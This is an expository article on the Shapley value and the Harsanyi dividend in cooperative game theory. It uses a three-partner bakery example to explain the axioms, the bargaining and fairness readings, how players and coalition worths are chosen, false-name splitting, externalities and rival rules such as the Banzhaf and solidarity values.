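# The Shapley value and the Harsanyi dividend: dividing a joint outcome among the players who produced it

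## The problem of dividing a joint outcome

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group produces together among its members. It belongs to cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve by agreement and how their members may share it. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley derived the rule in *Notes on the N-Person Game — II* (1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and published it in a journal two years later. The Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of a group's output that none of its smaller subgroups accounts for. The Shapley value divides each group's dividend equally among its members.

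### Three people and one business

Suppose A bakes bread, B runs a coffee shop and C owns a delivery van. They can work alone, in pairs or all together, and they know roughly how many thousands of dollars each arrangement would earn in a year.

| Who works together | What they do | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | sells bread at the bakery door | 12 |
| B | sells coffee | 6 |
| C | has a van and nothing to deliver | 0 |
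| A and B | sell bread and coffee in one shop | 30 |
| A and C | sell bread at the door and deliver it | 24 |
| B and C | sell coffee, which does not travel | 6 |
| A, B and C | do all of it | 36 |

They decide to do all of it. How should they divide the 36?

Game theorists call A, B and C the players, and the three together the player set, N. Players can also be firms, or factors of production such as land and labour. Any subset of the players is a coalition, and the coalition of all the players is the grand coalition. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the number in the right-hand column, so v(AB) is 30. The empty coalition has a worth of zero. The player set and the worths of all the coalitions make up the game, and the Shapley value uses no other information. Who had the idea for the business, or who works the longest hours, matters only if it changes one of the seven numbers.

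Saying that A and B are "worth 30" together makes sense only if they can split the 30 however they like, with each dollar that A gives up becoming a dollar for B. This assumption is called transferable utility. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes it as the presence of money that can move payoff from one player to any other at a rate of one to one. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, adds that the players must measure their utility on the same scale. The assumption is probably close enough to the truth for three shopkeepers of similar means. It would be worse if one of them were destitute, or if they were sharing something like leisure or prestige.

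A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in the coalition's worth when the player joins. C's marginal contribution is 12 when C joins A, since the worth goes from 12 to 24, and 0 when C joins B. It is 6 when C joins A and B, who already sell bread in the coffee shop, because some people who would have had bread delivered now walk to the shop instead. C's contribution therefore depends on which coalition C joins, and most of the difficulty of dividing a joint outcome comes from this.

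In the bakery game, coalitions never lose money by joining together. This property is called superadditivity, and it holds in general when, for any two coalitions S and T with no member in common, the worth of their union is at least v(S) + v(T). B and C just meet this condition, since they are worth 6 together and 6 and 0 apart. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, warns against taking superadditivity for granted, because bringing two groups together can be expensive. The formula for the Shapley value works without it, but there may then be no reason to divide v(N), because the players might earn more by staying apart, as Serrano points out.

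### Why the obvious rules fail

The partners might start by paying each person what he or she could earn alone. That takes 12 + 6 + 0 = 18 and leaves 18, the gain from working together, still to be divided. Splitting this gain evenly gives A 18, B 12 and C 6. These payments add up to the full 36, but they don't depend on what each pair could earn together. And if a fourth partner D joined who added nothing to any coalition, D would still receive a quarter of the gain, 4.5.

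A more businesslike idea is to pay each person what the firm would lose if they left. Without A, the others would make 6, so A's departure costs 30. B's departure costs 12 and C's costs 6. These losses are called marginal contributions to the grand coalition, and paying people by their marginal contribution is an old principle in economics. But 30 + 12 + 6 = 48, and the business makes only 36. Hart (1990) notes in *Advances in Value Theory* that, for games in general, the sum of these losses usually differs from v(N), so the payments either exceed the total available or leave part of it undistributed. In the bakery the sum is too large because some of the profit depends on two people at once. Bread sales in the coffee shop stop if either A or B leaves, so the profit from them is counted in both marginal contributions.

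The partners could scale their claims down to fit the profit, but this can take money from a partner whose work has nothing to do with the others'. Cutting each claim by a quarter gives 22.5, 9 and 4.5, which add up to 36. Now suppose D joins, repairing watches, and adds exactly 10 to the profit of any coalition and earns 10 alone. The claims then total 58 and the profit is 46, so scaling leaves D with about 7.9. D would lose about 2.1 by joining, and that money would go to the other three, who did nothing to earn it.

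The partners could instead imagine the business growing one person at a time and pay each person the increase he or she brings. These payments always add up to 36. If the partners arrive in the order A, B, C, then A gets 12, B gets 18 and C gets 6. If they arrive in the order C, B, A, then C gets 0, B gets 6 and A gets 30. B gets three times as much in the first order as in the second, but when all three start the business at the same time, there is no actual order to base the payments on.

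Another answer game theory gives to such disputes is the core, the set of divisions of v(N) that give every coalition at least its own worth. An equal split of 12 each is outside the core, because A and B would get 24 together but could make 30 without C. But the core can contain many divisions. In the bakery game, some give A as little as 18 and others as much as 30. The core can also be empty. In Serrano's example, three people vote on how to divide a prize and any two can take all of it, so whatever division is proposed, two of them can do better by themselves.

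The Shapley value gives A 22, B 10 and C 4. A short list of axioms uniquely determines these numbers. Splitting each coalition's dividend equally among its members gives the same result, as does averaging each player's arrival payments over all orderings.

### What Shapley set out to do

Shapley wanted to fill a gap in game theory, not to settle quarrels between partners. The theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the book usually taken as the start of the field, assumes that players can assign a number, a utility, to every prospect a game might lead to, such as a sum of money or a lottery ticket. In *A Value for n-Person Games*, Shapley (1953) observed that anyone applying the theory would also want to count "having to play a game" as a prospect. Without a utility for that prospect, the theory could handle only fairly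 simple situations, in which no game depends on another.

The bakery shows why somebody might need such a number. Suppose that A does not have the premises yet and can lease them for a year for 15, on top of the costs already in the table, but must sign before discussing terms with B and C. The lease would buy A a place in that negotiation. A should sign if the place is worth 22, but not if it is worth only the 12 that A can earn alone.

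Von Neumann and Morgenstern could already value games in which cooperation brings no gain, since each player's prospects are just his or her solo worth. For games in which cooperation does bring a gain, which they called essential, their theory typically offered whole sets of possible divisions. Shapley assigned each player a single number and proved that three axioms are enough to determine it. He also kept three assumptions from the older theory: that utility is objective and transferable, that players cooperate, and that the worths of the coalitions describe the game adequately.

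### What a player can expect, and what a player deserves

On Shapley's original reading, the 22 is an estimate of what taking part is worth to A before anyone knows how the bargaining will go. Hart explains the Shapley value the same way, as an advance evaluation of a player's expected payoffs, comparable to the utility of a lottery.

Unlike a lottery, though, a negotiation has no known odds. People's preferences also differ, so it is unclear whose utility the 22 represents. In *The expected utility of playing a game* (1988), the economist Alvin Roth recalls being unable to tell a graduate class which comparisons the number would support. *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility* (Roth, 1977) gives an answer, proving that the value equals the utility of playing the game exactly when the player is neutral to two kinds of risk. A player who is neutral to ordinary risk values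 a coin toss for 20 or nothing the same as 10 for certain. Strategic risk is the uncertainty of dealing with other people. If two players must agree on how to split 10 or else get nothing, a player who is neutral to strategic risk values the position at 5. A player who expects to be out-talked might sell it for 4, in which case the Shapley value is too high for that player.

Bargaining can also produce the Shapley value, if the rules are right. Serrano describes a procedure that Hart and the economist Andreu Mas-Colell analysed. In its simplest version, a player chosen at random, with equal probability for each, proposes a division. If all the others accept, they carry it out. If anyone refuses, the proposer drops out with nothing and the rest start again.

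To see what happens in the bakery, begin with what the pairs would do. Suppose that B has dropped out. If C proposes, A can refuse and make 12 alone, so C offers A 12 and keeps 12. If A proposes, C has nothing to fall back on, and A keeps all 24. On average A gets 18 and C gets 6. The same reasoning gives A 18 and B 12 when C is out, and B 6 and C nothing when A is out. Now put all three at the table:

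| Proposer | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Average | 22 | 10 | 4 |

The proposer keeps 30, 12 or 6, depending on who proposes. These claims added up to 48 when all the players made them at once, but here only one player makes a claim at a time. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the Shapley value is the only outcome to expect from such a procedure, provided that the players' strategies do not depend on what happened earlier in the talks. This is decent support for reading the value as a forecast, but it requires that the players have an equal chance of proposing. If A always proposed, A would get 30.

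The other reading treats the value as what each player fairly deserves. It came later, partly through accounting. Shubik (1962), in *Incentives, Decentralized Control, the Assignment of Joint Costs and Internal Pricing*, suggested that Shapley's axioms could serve as accounting conventions for assigning costs that several divisions of a firm incur together. The books must balance, so every dollar has to be assigned to some division. Shubik was mainly interested in giving managers sensible incentives and had little to say about fairness, but he changed the use of the value from estimating what a player would get to deciding what a division should be charged.

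Shapley used both kinds of language. The 1967 paper begins by calling the value a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth" to a coalition formed at random. It later applies the value to a landowner and some landless peasants, and calls the result a "fair division", to compare with what a competitive labour market would pay. If a field yields 9 with one labourer and 12 with two, the value gives the landowner 7 and each of the two labourers 2.5. A competitive wage would equal what the last labourer adds, 3, and leave the landowner with 6. With different yields, the value can give the labourers more than the competitive wage.

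Serrano reported in 2007 that economists usually see the value as a good normative answer, on the principle that people who contribute more to the groups they belong to should get more. Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, argues for the value's fairness without mentioning coalitions. For example, two firms might share a building. Both need the lift, which costs 10, and only one needs the loading dock, which costs 4. If the users of each facility split its cost equally, one firm pays 9 and the other 5. Dubey put questions of this sort to high-school students, actors, fashion designers and politicians, who invariably found the equal split obvious. Dubey then proved that any game with transferable utility can be described in terms of such facilities, and that the equal split always agrees with the Shapley value. How much this justifies is open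 to doubt, because the facilities in the proof need not correspond to anything in the actual business, and people's intuitions about a real lift may not carry over to an imaginary one.

The two readings call for different evidence. If the bakery partners bargain and A gets 27, the forecast of 22 was wrong, and the reason might be A's patience or the rules of the talks. The result is not evidence about whether A deserved 27. Someone who thinks C should get more than 4 because C has three children to feed is disputing the verdict, and could still accept the forecast.

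## Fixing the players and the worth of each coalition

Before anyone can calculate the Shapley value or the Harsanyi dividends, someone has to decide who the players are and assign a number to the worth of every coalition. People who agree to use the Shapley value can still disagree about the result if they make these choices differently, and many disputes that seem to be about the rule are about these choices.

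### What the worths leave out

The table matters so much because Shapley assumed, as Axiom I of the 1951 memorandum, that the value depends only on the worths of the coalitions and not on how the coalitions come to have them. In that memorandum a "game" still meant the whole situation, so the axiom required two situations with the same worths to have the same division. In 1953 Shapley defined the value directly on the worths, and later writers have mostly done the same. Dubey calls the axiom "long forgotten" but argues that it still has significant content.

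Suppose an engineer and a machinist can make 12 by building a pump together, and nothing apart. A second engineer can build the same pump alone, but someone who bought a patent can block its sale, so those two also make 12 together and nothing apart. By Axiom I both pairs must divide the money in the same way, and the Shapley value gives everyone 6. Anyone who thinks this gives the patent holder too much can either reject the axiom or change the worths to what the engineer would make if the patent did not exist. The engineer is then worth 12 alone, and the patent holder gets nothing.

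Partners who want to reward longer hours can pay for each person's time first and then divide what remains. Axiom I also allows Dubey to replace a real business with imaginary shared facilities that have the same worths.

### Who counts as a player

Suppose a factory has an owner and ten workers. It makes nothing without the owner, and with the owner it makes 1 for each worker who turns up. The Shapley value gives the owner 5 and each worker 0.5. An owner might cite these numbers in a wage negotiation, and a worker might object that the owner did not create the factory alone. Builders put it up, engineers designed the machines, and the owner's parents left the money that paid for it. If these people are also counted as players, the owner's share falls.

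The objection is right about the owner, but it doesn't help the workers. If we add a builder, without whom there would be no factory, a worker adds 1 only when arriving after both the owner and the builder. This happens in a third of the orderings, so each worker gets 0.33, while the owner and the builder get 3.33 each. The ten workers' total falls from 5 to 3.33, and the difference goes to the builder, who finished the job years ago.

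Whether to include the builder in the table depends on what the numbers are for. A forecast of the wage talks should leave the builder out, because the builder cannot take the factory back. Someone deciding who deserves credit for the factory's output has more reason to include the builder, but should then also count what the builder has already received.

Donors in the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can with their money, have had a similar argument. Suppose a project needs 1,000 dollars from each of two donors and would then do 15 units of good, while either donor could do 10 units by giving elsewhere. Dividing the 15 equally credits each donor with 7.5, which suggests that both should give elsewhere. This is good advice if neither has decided, because together they would then do 20 units of good. But if one has already paid, the other is choosing between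 adding 15 units and adding 10, and should fund the project. One side concludes that a donor who has committed is no longer a player and should be treated as part of the background. The other side replies that donors could exploit this rule by pledging early to a favourite cause and leaving others to complete it.

### When one player becomes two

Suppose a job worth 12 needs both P and Q, and neither can earn anything without the other. The Shapley value gives each of them 6. Now Q registers as two firms, and the job needs both of them as well as P. All three players are in the same position, so each gets 4. Q now collects 8 in total, and P loses 2 even though the work hasn't changed.

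In general, if a job needs n players and one of them splits into k, that player's share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). Q could take about 10.9 of the 12 by splitting into ten firms. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) examines this problem in payments for data, where one supplier can submit under several names, and proves that no payment rule can both give every submitted name its exact Shapley value and guarantee that no supplier gains by adding names.

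Players can also increase their payoff by copying, not only by splitting. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) considers sellers who submit replicas of their data. If two sellers hold the same data and a buyer will pay 12 for it, each gets 6. If one of them uploads a second copy under a new name, each name gets 4 and the copier collects 8, though the buyer gets no new data.

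Splitting can also reduce a player's total share. If the job needs P and only one of Q's two firms, the firms are substitutes, so they get 2 each and P gets 8. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) finds both gains and losses in voting bodies whose members have different numbers of votes, using the Shapley value to measure power. In a body of n members, a member who splits into two can multiply his or her share by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is less than 2. Splitting has less effect when the players are already small. In Shapley's 1967 model of farmers who pool their land and labour, breaking small farmers into even smaller ones hardly changes what each original farm receives.

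Another rule, the Banzhaf value, removes the incentive for a player to split in two. It averages a player's marginal contributions, giving equal weight to every coalition the player could join. The game theorist Ehud Lehrer showed in 1988, as Besner recounts, that under this rule two players who merge receive exactly the sum of what they received apart. In the example, P and Q get 6 each before the split. Afterwards, P and each of Q's two firms get 3, so Q still has 6, but the payments add up to 9, leaving 3 of the 12 undistributed.

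Whether Q's extra 2 is a flaw depends on who controls the two firms. If Q signs for both, Q makes a single decision, and the table should list one player. If Q dies and leaves the firms to two heirs, neither of whom can act for the other, P needs the consent of both, and 4 each is a sensible forecast of the bargain. Whether the heirs deserve 8 between them is less clear, since together they bring no more than Q did.

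Shubik points out that inside a company, management decides how many players there are. If two divisions share a computer system that costs 12 regardless of who uses it, each pays 6. If head office then splits one of them in two, each of the three divisions pays 4, so the division it left intact pays a third less than before.

### What a coalition is worth

In the bakery table A is worth 12 alone. That number assumes that B and C are simply absent, but if A stays out of the partnership they will still be in town. Suppose that B, carrying on as usual, would sell a few pastries and bring A's profit down to 9. Out of spite, B could also sell cheap bread at a loss and bring it down to 6. With the other worths unchanged, the division comes out differently each time:

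| What the others do when A works alone | A's solo worth | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are absent | 12 | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| They carry on as they would | 9 | 21 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| They do their worst | 6 | 20 | 11 | 5 |

Every dollar off A's solo worth costs A a third of a dollar, and B and C gain a sixth each.

The traditional reading assumes that the other players are hostile. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used it, and Shapley's 1967 paper defines v(S) as what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the others do. Shapley adds that these worths will be too low if the worst threats would hurt the players who make them. In an example from Shubik, two players can make 10 together but can guarantee themselves nothing alone, so each has a Shapley value of 5. However, player 1 must lose 1,000 to hold player 2 to zero. If player 2 takes a course that yields 10, player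 1 does best to accept zero. Player 2 is in a much stronger position, even though their worths are identical. Harsanyi devised worths that also count what a player loses by carrying out a threat.

If the worst that traders can do to each other is refuse to trade, a coalition of them is worth the same whether the outsiders are hostile or absent. Shapley and Shubik call a situation a c-game if one number per coalition describes it adequately. For dividing costs within a firm, it usually makes sense to treat the outsiders as absent, since departments aren't expected to sabotage each other. For a negotiation between rivals, it is probably better to predict what the outsiders would actually do, because a player thinking of walking away has to consider that. The parties may not agree on the prediction, though.

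GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, ran into this problem in 2014. It thought that SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms, should receive at most 6 million dollars. A donor told GiveWell that they planned to give SCI 1 million, so GiveWell would recommend that its other donors give 1 million less, and SCI would end up with about 6 million. If the donor had kept quiet, SCI would have received about 7 million. The gift therefore adds 1 million to SCI's budget if the other donors don't adjust their giving. If they do, it adds nothing to the budget but frees 1 million for another use, and the gift's worth depends on that use.

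Even when everyone accepts one reading, there may be too many coalitions to evaluate, since twenty players can form more than a million. Shubik expects analysts to be able to rule out many of them quickly. Housman's *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games* (2001) extends the Shapley value to games in which some worths are unknown. Whether such a value exists and is unique depends heavily on the class of games considered.

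### The zero point

Since the empty coalition is worth zero, the players should first subtract from every coalition's worth anything that would happen even without them. Suppose the bakery building has a tenant upstairs who pays 5 in rent whatever A, B and C do. If the partners include the rent, the worth of every coalition with at least one member is overstated by 5, and the total to divide is 41 instead of 36. The formula then gives each partner an extra 1.67, and a fourth partner who contributed nothing would receive 1.25. If they subtract the rent, they can divide the 36 as before, and who gets the rent depends on who owns the building.

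### When outsiders form groups of their own

So far each reading has produced one number for each coalition. One number is not enough when a coalition's worth depends on how the outsiders group themselves, which game theorists call an externality between coalitions. *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2017) gives treaties, mergers and cartels as examples. A country that stays out of a treaty may gain a lot if all the others sign and little if they do not. Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed in 1963 to describe such cases by giving each coalition a separate worth for every way of grouping the outsiders.

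de Clippel and Serrano (2007), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, use an example in which three people can produce something that benefits everyone. All three together are worth 24, and the pairs are worth 12, 13 and 14. A person who stays out while the other two cooperate enjoys a benefit of 9 for free, but gets nothing if they don't cooperate. No single number describes what that person is worth alone. The division happens to come out the same either way, at 7.5, 8 and 8.5, because the externality affects all three people alike.

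In general the choice matters. McQuillin (2008), in *The extended and generalized Shapley value*, describes a game in which a, b and c are worth 1 together. Every smaller coalition gets 0, except that b gets −1 if all three stay apart. Several methods turn these numbers into an ordinary game and then apply the Shapley value:

| What the method assumes about a and c when b is alone | b's solo worth | b gets |
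|---|---|---|
| They stay apart | −1 | 0 |
| Either case, with equal weight | −1/2 | 1/6 |
| They join together | 0 | 1/3 |

De Clippel and Serrano use the assumption in the top row as a benchmark, then limit how far externalities may move a player's payoff from it. Macho-Stadler and colleagues take the average, and McQuillin assumes that the outsiders join together. Roger Myerson's older method, from 1977, gives b 2/3, more than a or c gets. McQuillin finds it hard to see why a player should gain from a penalty that falls on nobody else, which seems a fair complaint. All four methods reduce to the Shapley value when there are no externalities. With externalities, natural versions of Shapley's axioms allow more than one division, so choosing between them takes a further assumption about the outsiders.

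### Costs and savings

Partners who share a cost can divide either the cost itself or what they save by sharing it. With the Shapley value they end up paying the same. Let c(S) be the cost of serving coalition S, and define the savings s(S) as the members' solo costs added together, minus c(S). When player i joins a coalition, its savings rise by i's solo cost minus the extra cost that i causes. Averaging over all the orderings gives

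share of savings = solo cost − share of cost.

The two firms in the building with the lift and the loading dock have solo costs of 10 and 14 and a joint cost of 14, so they save 10. Each gets 5 of the savings, so they pay 5 and 9, as they did when they divided the costs directly. Under other rules, the payments can depend on whether the firms divide the costs or the savings. For example, each firm would pay 7 if they split the cost equally, but they would pay 5 and 9 if they split the savings equally.

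The same holds for profits. Shubik describes a brokerage with three customers who bring in 100, 50 and 200 and use a communication network with a fixed cost of 100. The Shapley value of the profits is 66.67, 16.67 and 166.67, which is what each customer brings in minus a third of the cost. The third customer uses the network twice as much as either of the others but pays no more for it, because heavier use does not raise the cost of any coalition. If it did, the worths would have to include the extra cost.

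### How a bad choice shows itself

Some mistakes are visible in the table. In de Clippel and Serrano's example, an analyst might give each person a solo worth of 9, the benefit of staying out while the other two cooperate. Two people would then be worth 18 separately and at most 14 together, which makes cooperation look wasteful. But they cannot both get that benefit, since each needs the other to cooperate. When a coalition is worth less than its parts, it helps to check whether the numbers come from situations that could not all occur together.

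A mistake about the players is easier to catch by changing the list and recalculating. If merging two names that belong to the same person changes what everyone else gets, the original division depended on how that person had registered. Recalculating also helps when the parties disagree about a coalition's worth. In the bakery, the three readings of A's solo worth move A's share only between 20 and 22, so the partners might settle on any of them. In the factory, adding nine past contributors, each as necessary as the owner, would cut the owner's share from 5 to about 0.9, so the parties would have to agree on who the players are before the calculation could help them.

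## Choosing the axioms

Once the bakery partners have agreed on the players and the worths, they still need a rule that turns the seven numbers in the table into three payments. Shapley wrote down a few properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have all of them. Game theorists call these properties axioms, though they need not be self-evident. Only the Shapley value satisfies them all, so anyone who objects to paying C 4 has to object either to a number in the table or to one of the axioms.

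### The four axioms

Write φᵢ(v) for the payment to player i in the game v. Textbooks usually list four axioms.

Efficiency means that the payments add up to the worth of the grand coalition:

Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N), summing over all the players i.

In the bakery the three payments must come to exactly 36.

Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment. With S ∪ {i} standing for the coalition S after i has joined it,

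if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).

P and Q, whose job needed them both, are interchangeable in this way, but no two of the bakery partners are. Shapley stated symmetry as a condition on names. If the players swap names, their payments swap too and nothing else changes. Driessen (1991) notes in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory* that Shapley's version is stronger and implies equal pay for interchangeable players.

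The null-player axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing:

if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.

Some authors replace the null player axiom with the dummy axiom, under which a player who adds exactly their solo worth to every coalition receives that worth. The watch repairer, who adds 10 to any group, would get 10. Given the other three axioms, the choice makes no difference, because we can treat the watch repairs as a separate game worth 10, and the repairer is then a null player in what remains.

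Linearity concerns several games at once. If the partners also run a market stall, we can add the worth of each coalition in the bakery to its worth at the stall and get a combined game. We can also multiply every worth in a game by the same number. Linearity means that the payments follow along:

φ(av + bw) = aφ(v) + bφ(w) for any games v and w and any numbers a and b.

If every worth in the bakery doubles, everyone's payment doubles. If the partners put the bakery and the stall in one ledger, each gets the sum of what he or she would get from the two separately.

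### Shapley's list of three

In 1953 Shapley listed only three axioms: symmetry, additivity and the carrier axiom. A coalition T is a carrier if players outside T add nothing to any coalition, so that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every coalition S, where S ∩ T is the set of players in both S and T. The carrier axiom requires the payoffs to the members of any carrier T to sum to v(T).

Narahari (2012) explains in *The Shapley Value* that this condition implies both efficiency and the null-player axiom. The player set N is always a carrier, so the payments to all the players add up to v(N). Suppose that D joins the bakery and adds nothing to any coalition. Then A, B and C form a carrier, and so do all four players. Both groups must receive 36, which leaves nothing for D. The converse also holds. Everyone outside a carrier is a null player, so if null players get nothing and the payments add up to v(N),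 the members of the carrier must share the whole amount.

The axioms' names vary from text to text. In the encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, Sobolev lists Shapley's three axioms but calls the carrier condition "efficiency" and additivity "linearity".

Additivity is the part of linearity that deals with sums:

φ(v + w) = φ(v) + φ(w).

Additivity already implies that a rule scales correctly by fractions. Adding a game to itself shows that φ(2v) = 2φ(v), and similar steps give halves, thirds and every other fraction. These steps don't work for the square root of 2. Mathematicians can construct additive rules that scale correctly by every fraction but not by that number, though such rules don't arise in practice.

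The other axioms exclude these rules anyway. In a unanimity game, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of a given set T, and 0 otherwise. Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom fix the payments in any multiple of such a game, including a multiple by the square root of 2, and every game is a sum of such multiples. Shapley could therefore assume only additivity and derive linearity. Driessen calls additivity the most essential of the four axioms, because the other three fix the payments in unanimity games but not in most other games.

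### What each axiom excludes

If one of the four axioms followed from the others, we could save ourselves the trouble of defending it. None does. For each axiom there is a rule that breaks it and satisfies the other three:

| Rule | A | B | C | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 22 | 10 | 4 | none |
| Banzhaf value | 22.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 | efficiency |
| Marginal contributions in the order A, B, C | 12 | 18 | 6 | symmetry |
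| Equal split | 12 | 12 | 12 | null player |
| Equal split among players who are not null | 12 | 12 | 12 | linearity |

The Banzhaf value takes its name from John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to measure power in voting bodies. It gives the same weight to every coalition, including the empty one:

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summing over every S without i.

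A adds 12 to the empty coalition, 24 to B, 24 to C, and 30 to B and C together, for an average of 22.5. The same calculation gives B 10.5 and C 4.5. These payments add up to 37.5, 1.5 more than the 36 the partners have to divide. They could multiply each payment by 0.96 to correct the total, but the correct factor differs from game to game, so the scaled rule is no longer linear.

Giving players their marginal contributions in a fixed order can treat interchangeable players differently. If a job worth 12 needs both A and B, and A comes first, A gets nothing and B gets 12. The bakery example doesn't reveal this problem because no two partners are interchangeable.

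An equal split satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity. But if D joins and adds nothing, everyone gets 9, and D's 9 comes out of the other partners' shares.

The last rule in the table fixes this by leaving null players out of the split, but it breaks linearity. In the unanimity game of {A}, A earns 1 without help, so the rule gives A 1. In the unanimity game of {B, C}, B and C earn 1 together, so each gets 1/2. When the two games are added, the total is 2 and no player is null, so each player gets 2/3. Linearity would require A to get 1 and B and C to get 1/2 each.

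That example does not work for a list that replaces the null-player axiom with the dummy axiom, because A is a dummy in the combined game and the dummy axiom requires the rule to pay A 1. A better rule for that list first pays each player their solo worth, then splits the rest equally among the players who are not dummies. Suppose one job worth 1 needs A and B, and another worth 2 needs B and C. This rule pays A, B and C totals of 0.5, 1.5 and 1 when the jobs are separate games, but 1 each when they are combined into one.

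### Does the money have to add up?

Efficiency is hard to dispute when partners have 36 to divide. They can't pay out 37.5, and paying out 34 would leave 2 undivided. The axiom matters less for measuring how much influence each member of a council has, since the members' influence doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. The Banzhaf value is a reasonable measure for that purpose.

The more serious doubt is whether v(N) is the right total. Narahari points out that the Shapley value implicitly assumes that the grand coalition forms. If the partners quarrel and C leaves, A and B have only 30 to divide. Anyone who uses efficiency as a forecast is therefore predicting that the talks will succeed, a claim about people that experiments can test.

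### Need, solidarity and the null player

The null-player axiom fits the forecasting reading well, because a player whose absence leaves no one worse off has nothing to bargain with. The axiom also seems fair when the players are sharing a cost, since few people would want to charge a firm for a loading dock it never uses.

It is less comfortable when there is money to hand out. Suppose that D was a full partner until an illness last year and now adds nothing to any coalition. The axiom leaves D with zero, and many people would find that harsh. Several rules keep efficiency, symmetry and additivity and soften the treatment of null players. d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, describe two of them. An egalitarian Shapley value is a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split, in any fixed proportion. The solidarity value, which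 Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik proposed, imagines the players joining one at a time, like the Shapley value, but pays each newcomer the average marginal contribution of everyone then present. With D in the partnership, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 22 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Half Shapley value, half equal split | 15.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
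| Solidarity value | 13.25 | 9.42 | 7.25 | 6.08 |
| Equal split | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

None of these rules depends on need. The solidarity value gives D 6.08 whether D is ill or rich and idle, because the worths are the same in both cases. Partners who care about D's illness would probably do better to divide the profit by contribution and then agree on a separate transfer to D. The rules in the middle of the table make more sense for people who think group membership should count in itself.

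### What symmetry ignores

Symmetry is the natural assumption for someone who knows only the worths of the coalitions. If P and Q make identical contributions, a rule that gives P more must distinguish them by something other than those worths.

Suppose that a factory earns 100 a day and can run only if both its owner and a union of fifty workers agree. The two sides are interchangeable in the table of worths, so the Shapley value gives each side 50, or 1 per worker. The worths reflect that either side can stop production, but not that one side is a single person and the other is fifty. They also omit which side is more patient, took the larger risk, or worked longer.

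Some of these differences, such as extra hours, can be included in the worths. Patience and group size are harder to include, so weighted versions of the Shapley value account for them by dropping symmetry and giving the players unequal weights. The parties then have to agree on the weights, which may be no easier than agreeing on the payments.

### When games are combined

Linearity is the most questioned of the four axioms. *The Shapley value*, a set of lecture notes, describes symmetry and the dummy axiom as "clearly desirable", but additivity as harder to motivate in some cases.

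One good argument for linearity involves uncertainty. Narahari's example is a cricket match in which the toss matters. The game v describes what groups of players can achieve if the team wins the toss, and w describes what they can achieve if it loses. If the team wins the toss with probability p, the players face the game pv + (1 − p)w beforehand. Linearity ensures that each player expects the same payment whether the players settle the division before or after the toss. Another argument comes from cost sharing, where a bill for two services should equal the sum of the bills for each.

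A rule that breaks additivity also gives people a reason to fight about the books. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, study a rule that satisfies efficiency, equal pay for interchangeable players and the dummy axiom, but not linearity. With two partners, it divides their joint profit in proportion to what each could earn alone. Suppose that A and B run two businesses together:

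| | A alone | B alone | Together | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee shop | 12 | 6 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Market stall | 6 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Both, in separate ledgers | | | | 26 | 22 |
| Both, in one ledger | 18 | 18 | 48 | 24 | 24 |

A wants separate ledgers and B wants one, but under the Shapley value each gets 24 either way. Proportional division still has an advantage when farmers with unequal plots pool their land. Béal and colleagues show that it pays each farmer in proportion to the land they bring, which is simpler to explain than the Shapley payments. It doesn't apply to the three-person bakery, because it requires solo worths that are all positive or all negative, and C's is zero.

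R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made the classic objection to additivity in *Games and Decisions* (1957). They argued that people may play a combined game quite differently from its parts, so there is no reason to expect its value to be the sum of theirs. For example, A, B and C vote on a prize of 12, which any two of them can take. All three are in the same position, so each has a Shapley value of 4. A separate job worth 12 needs both A and B, who get 6 each. Additivity then gives A 10, B 10 and C 4 in the combined game. But A and B have to meet about the job anyway, and they can agree then to take the prize as well, which gives them the full 24 without C. The only division in the core of the combined game is 12 for A, 12 for B and nothing for C. In the vote alone, C was as likely as anyone to be in the winning pair, but the job probably removes that chance.

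The usual reply is that the axiom can be replaced. Other sets of axioms, such as one by the economist H. Peyton Young, lead to the Shapley value without mentioning sums of games. This helps someone who accepts the Shapley value and wants better reasons for it, but the difficulty in the example remains, because the Shapley value assigns 4 to C whatever axioms we derive it from. Anyone who is sure that C will end up with nothing has to reject one of Young's axioms too.

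I think the objection is strongest against the forecast, because someone deciding what C deserves doesn't need to care that A and B will be in the same room.

### How people divide money between others

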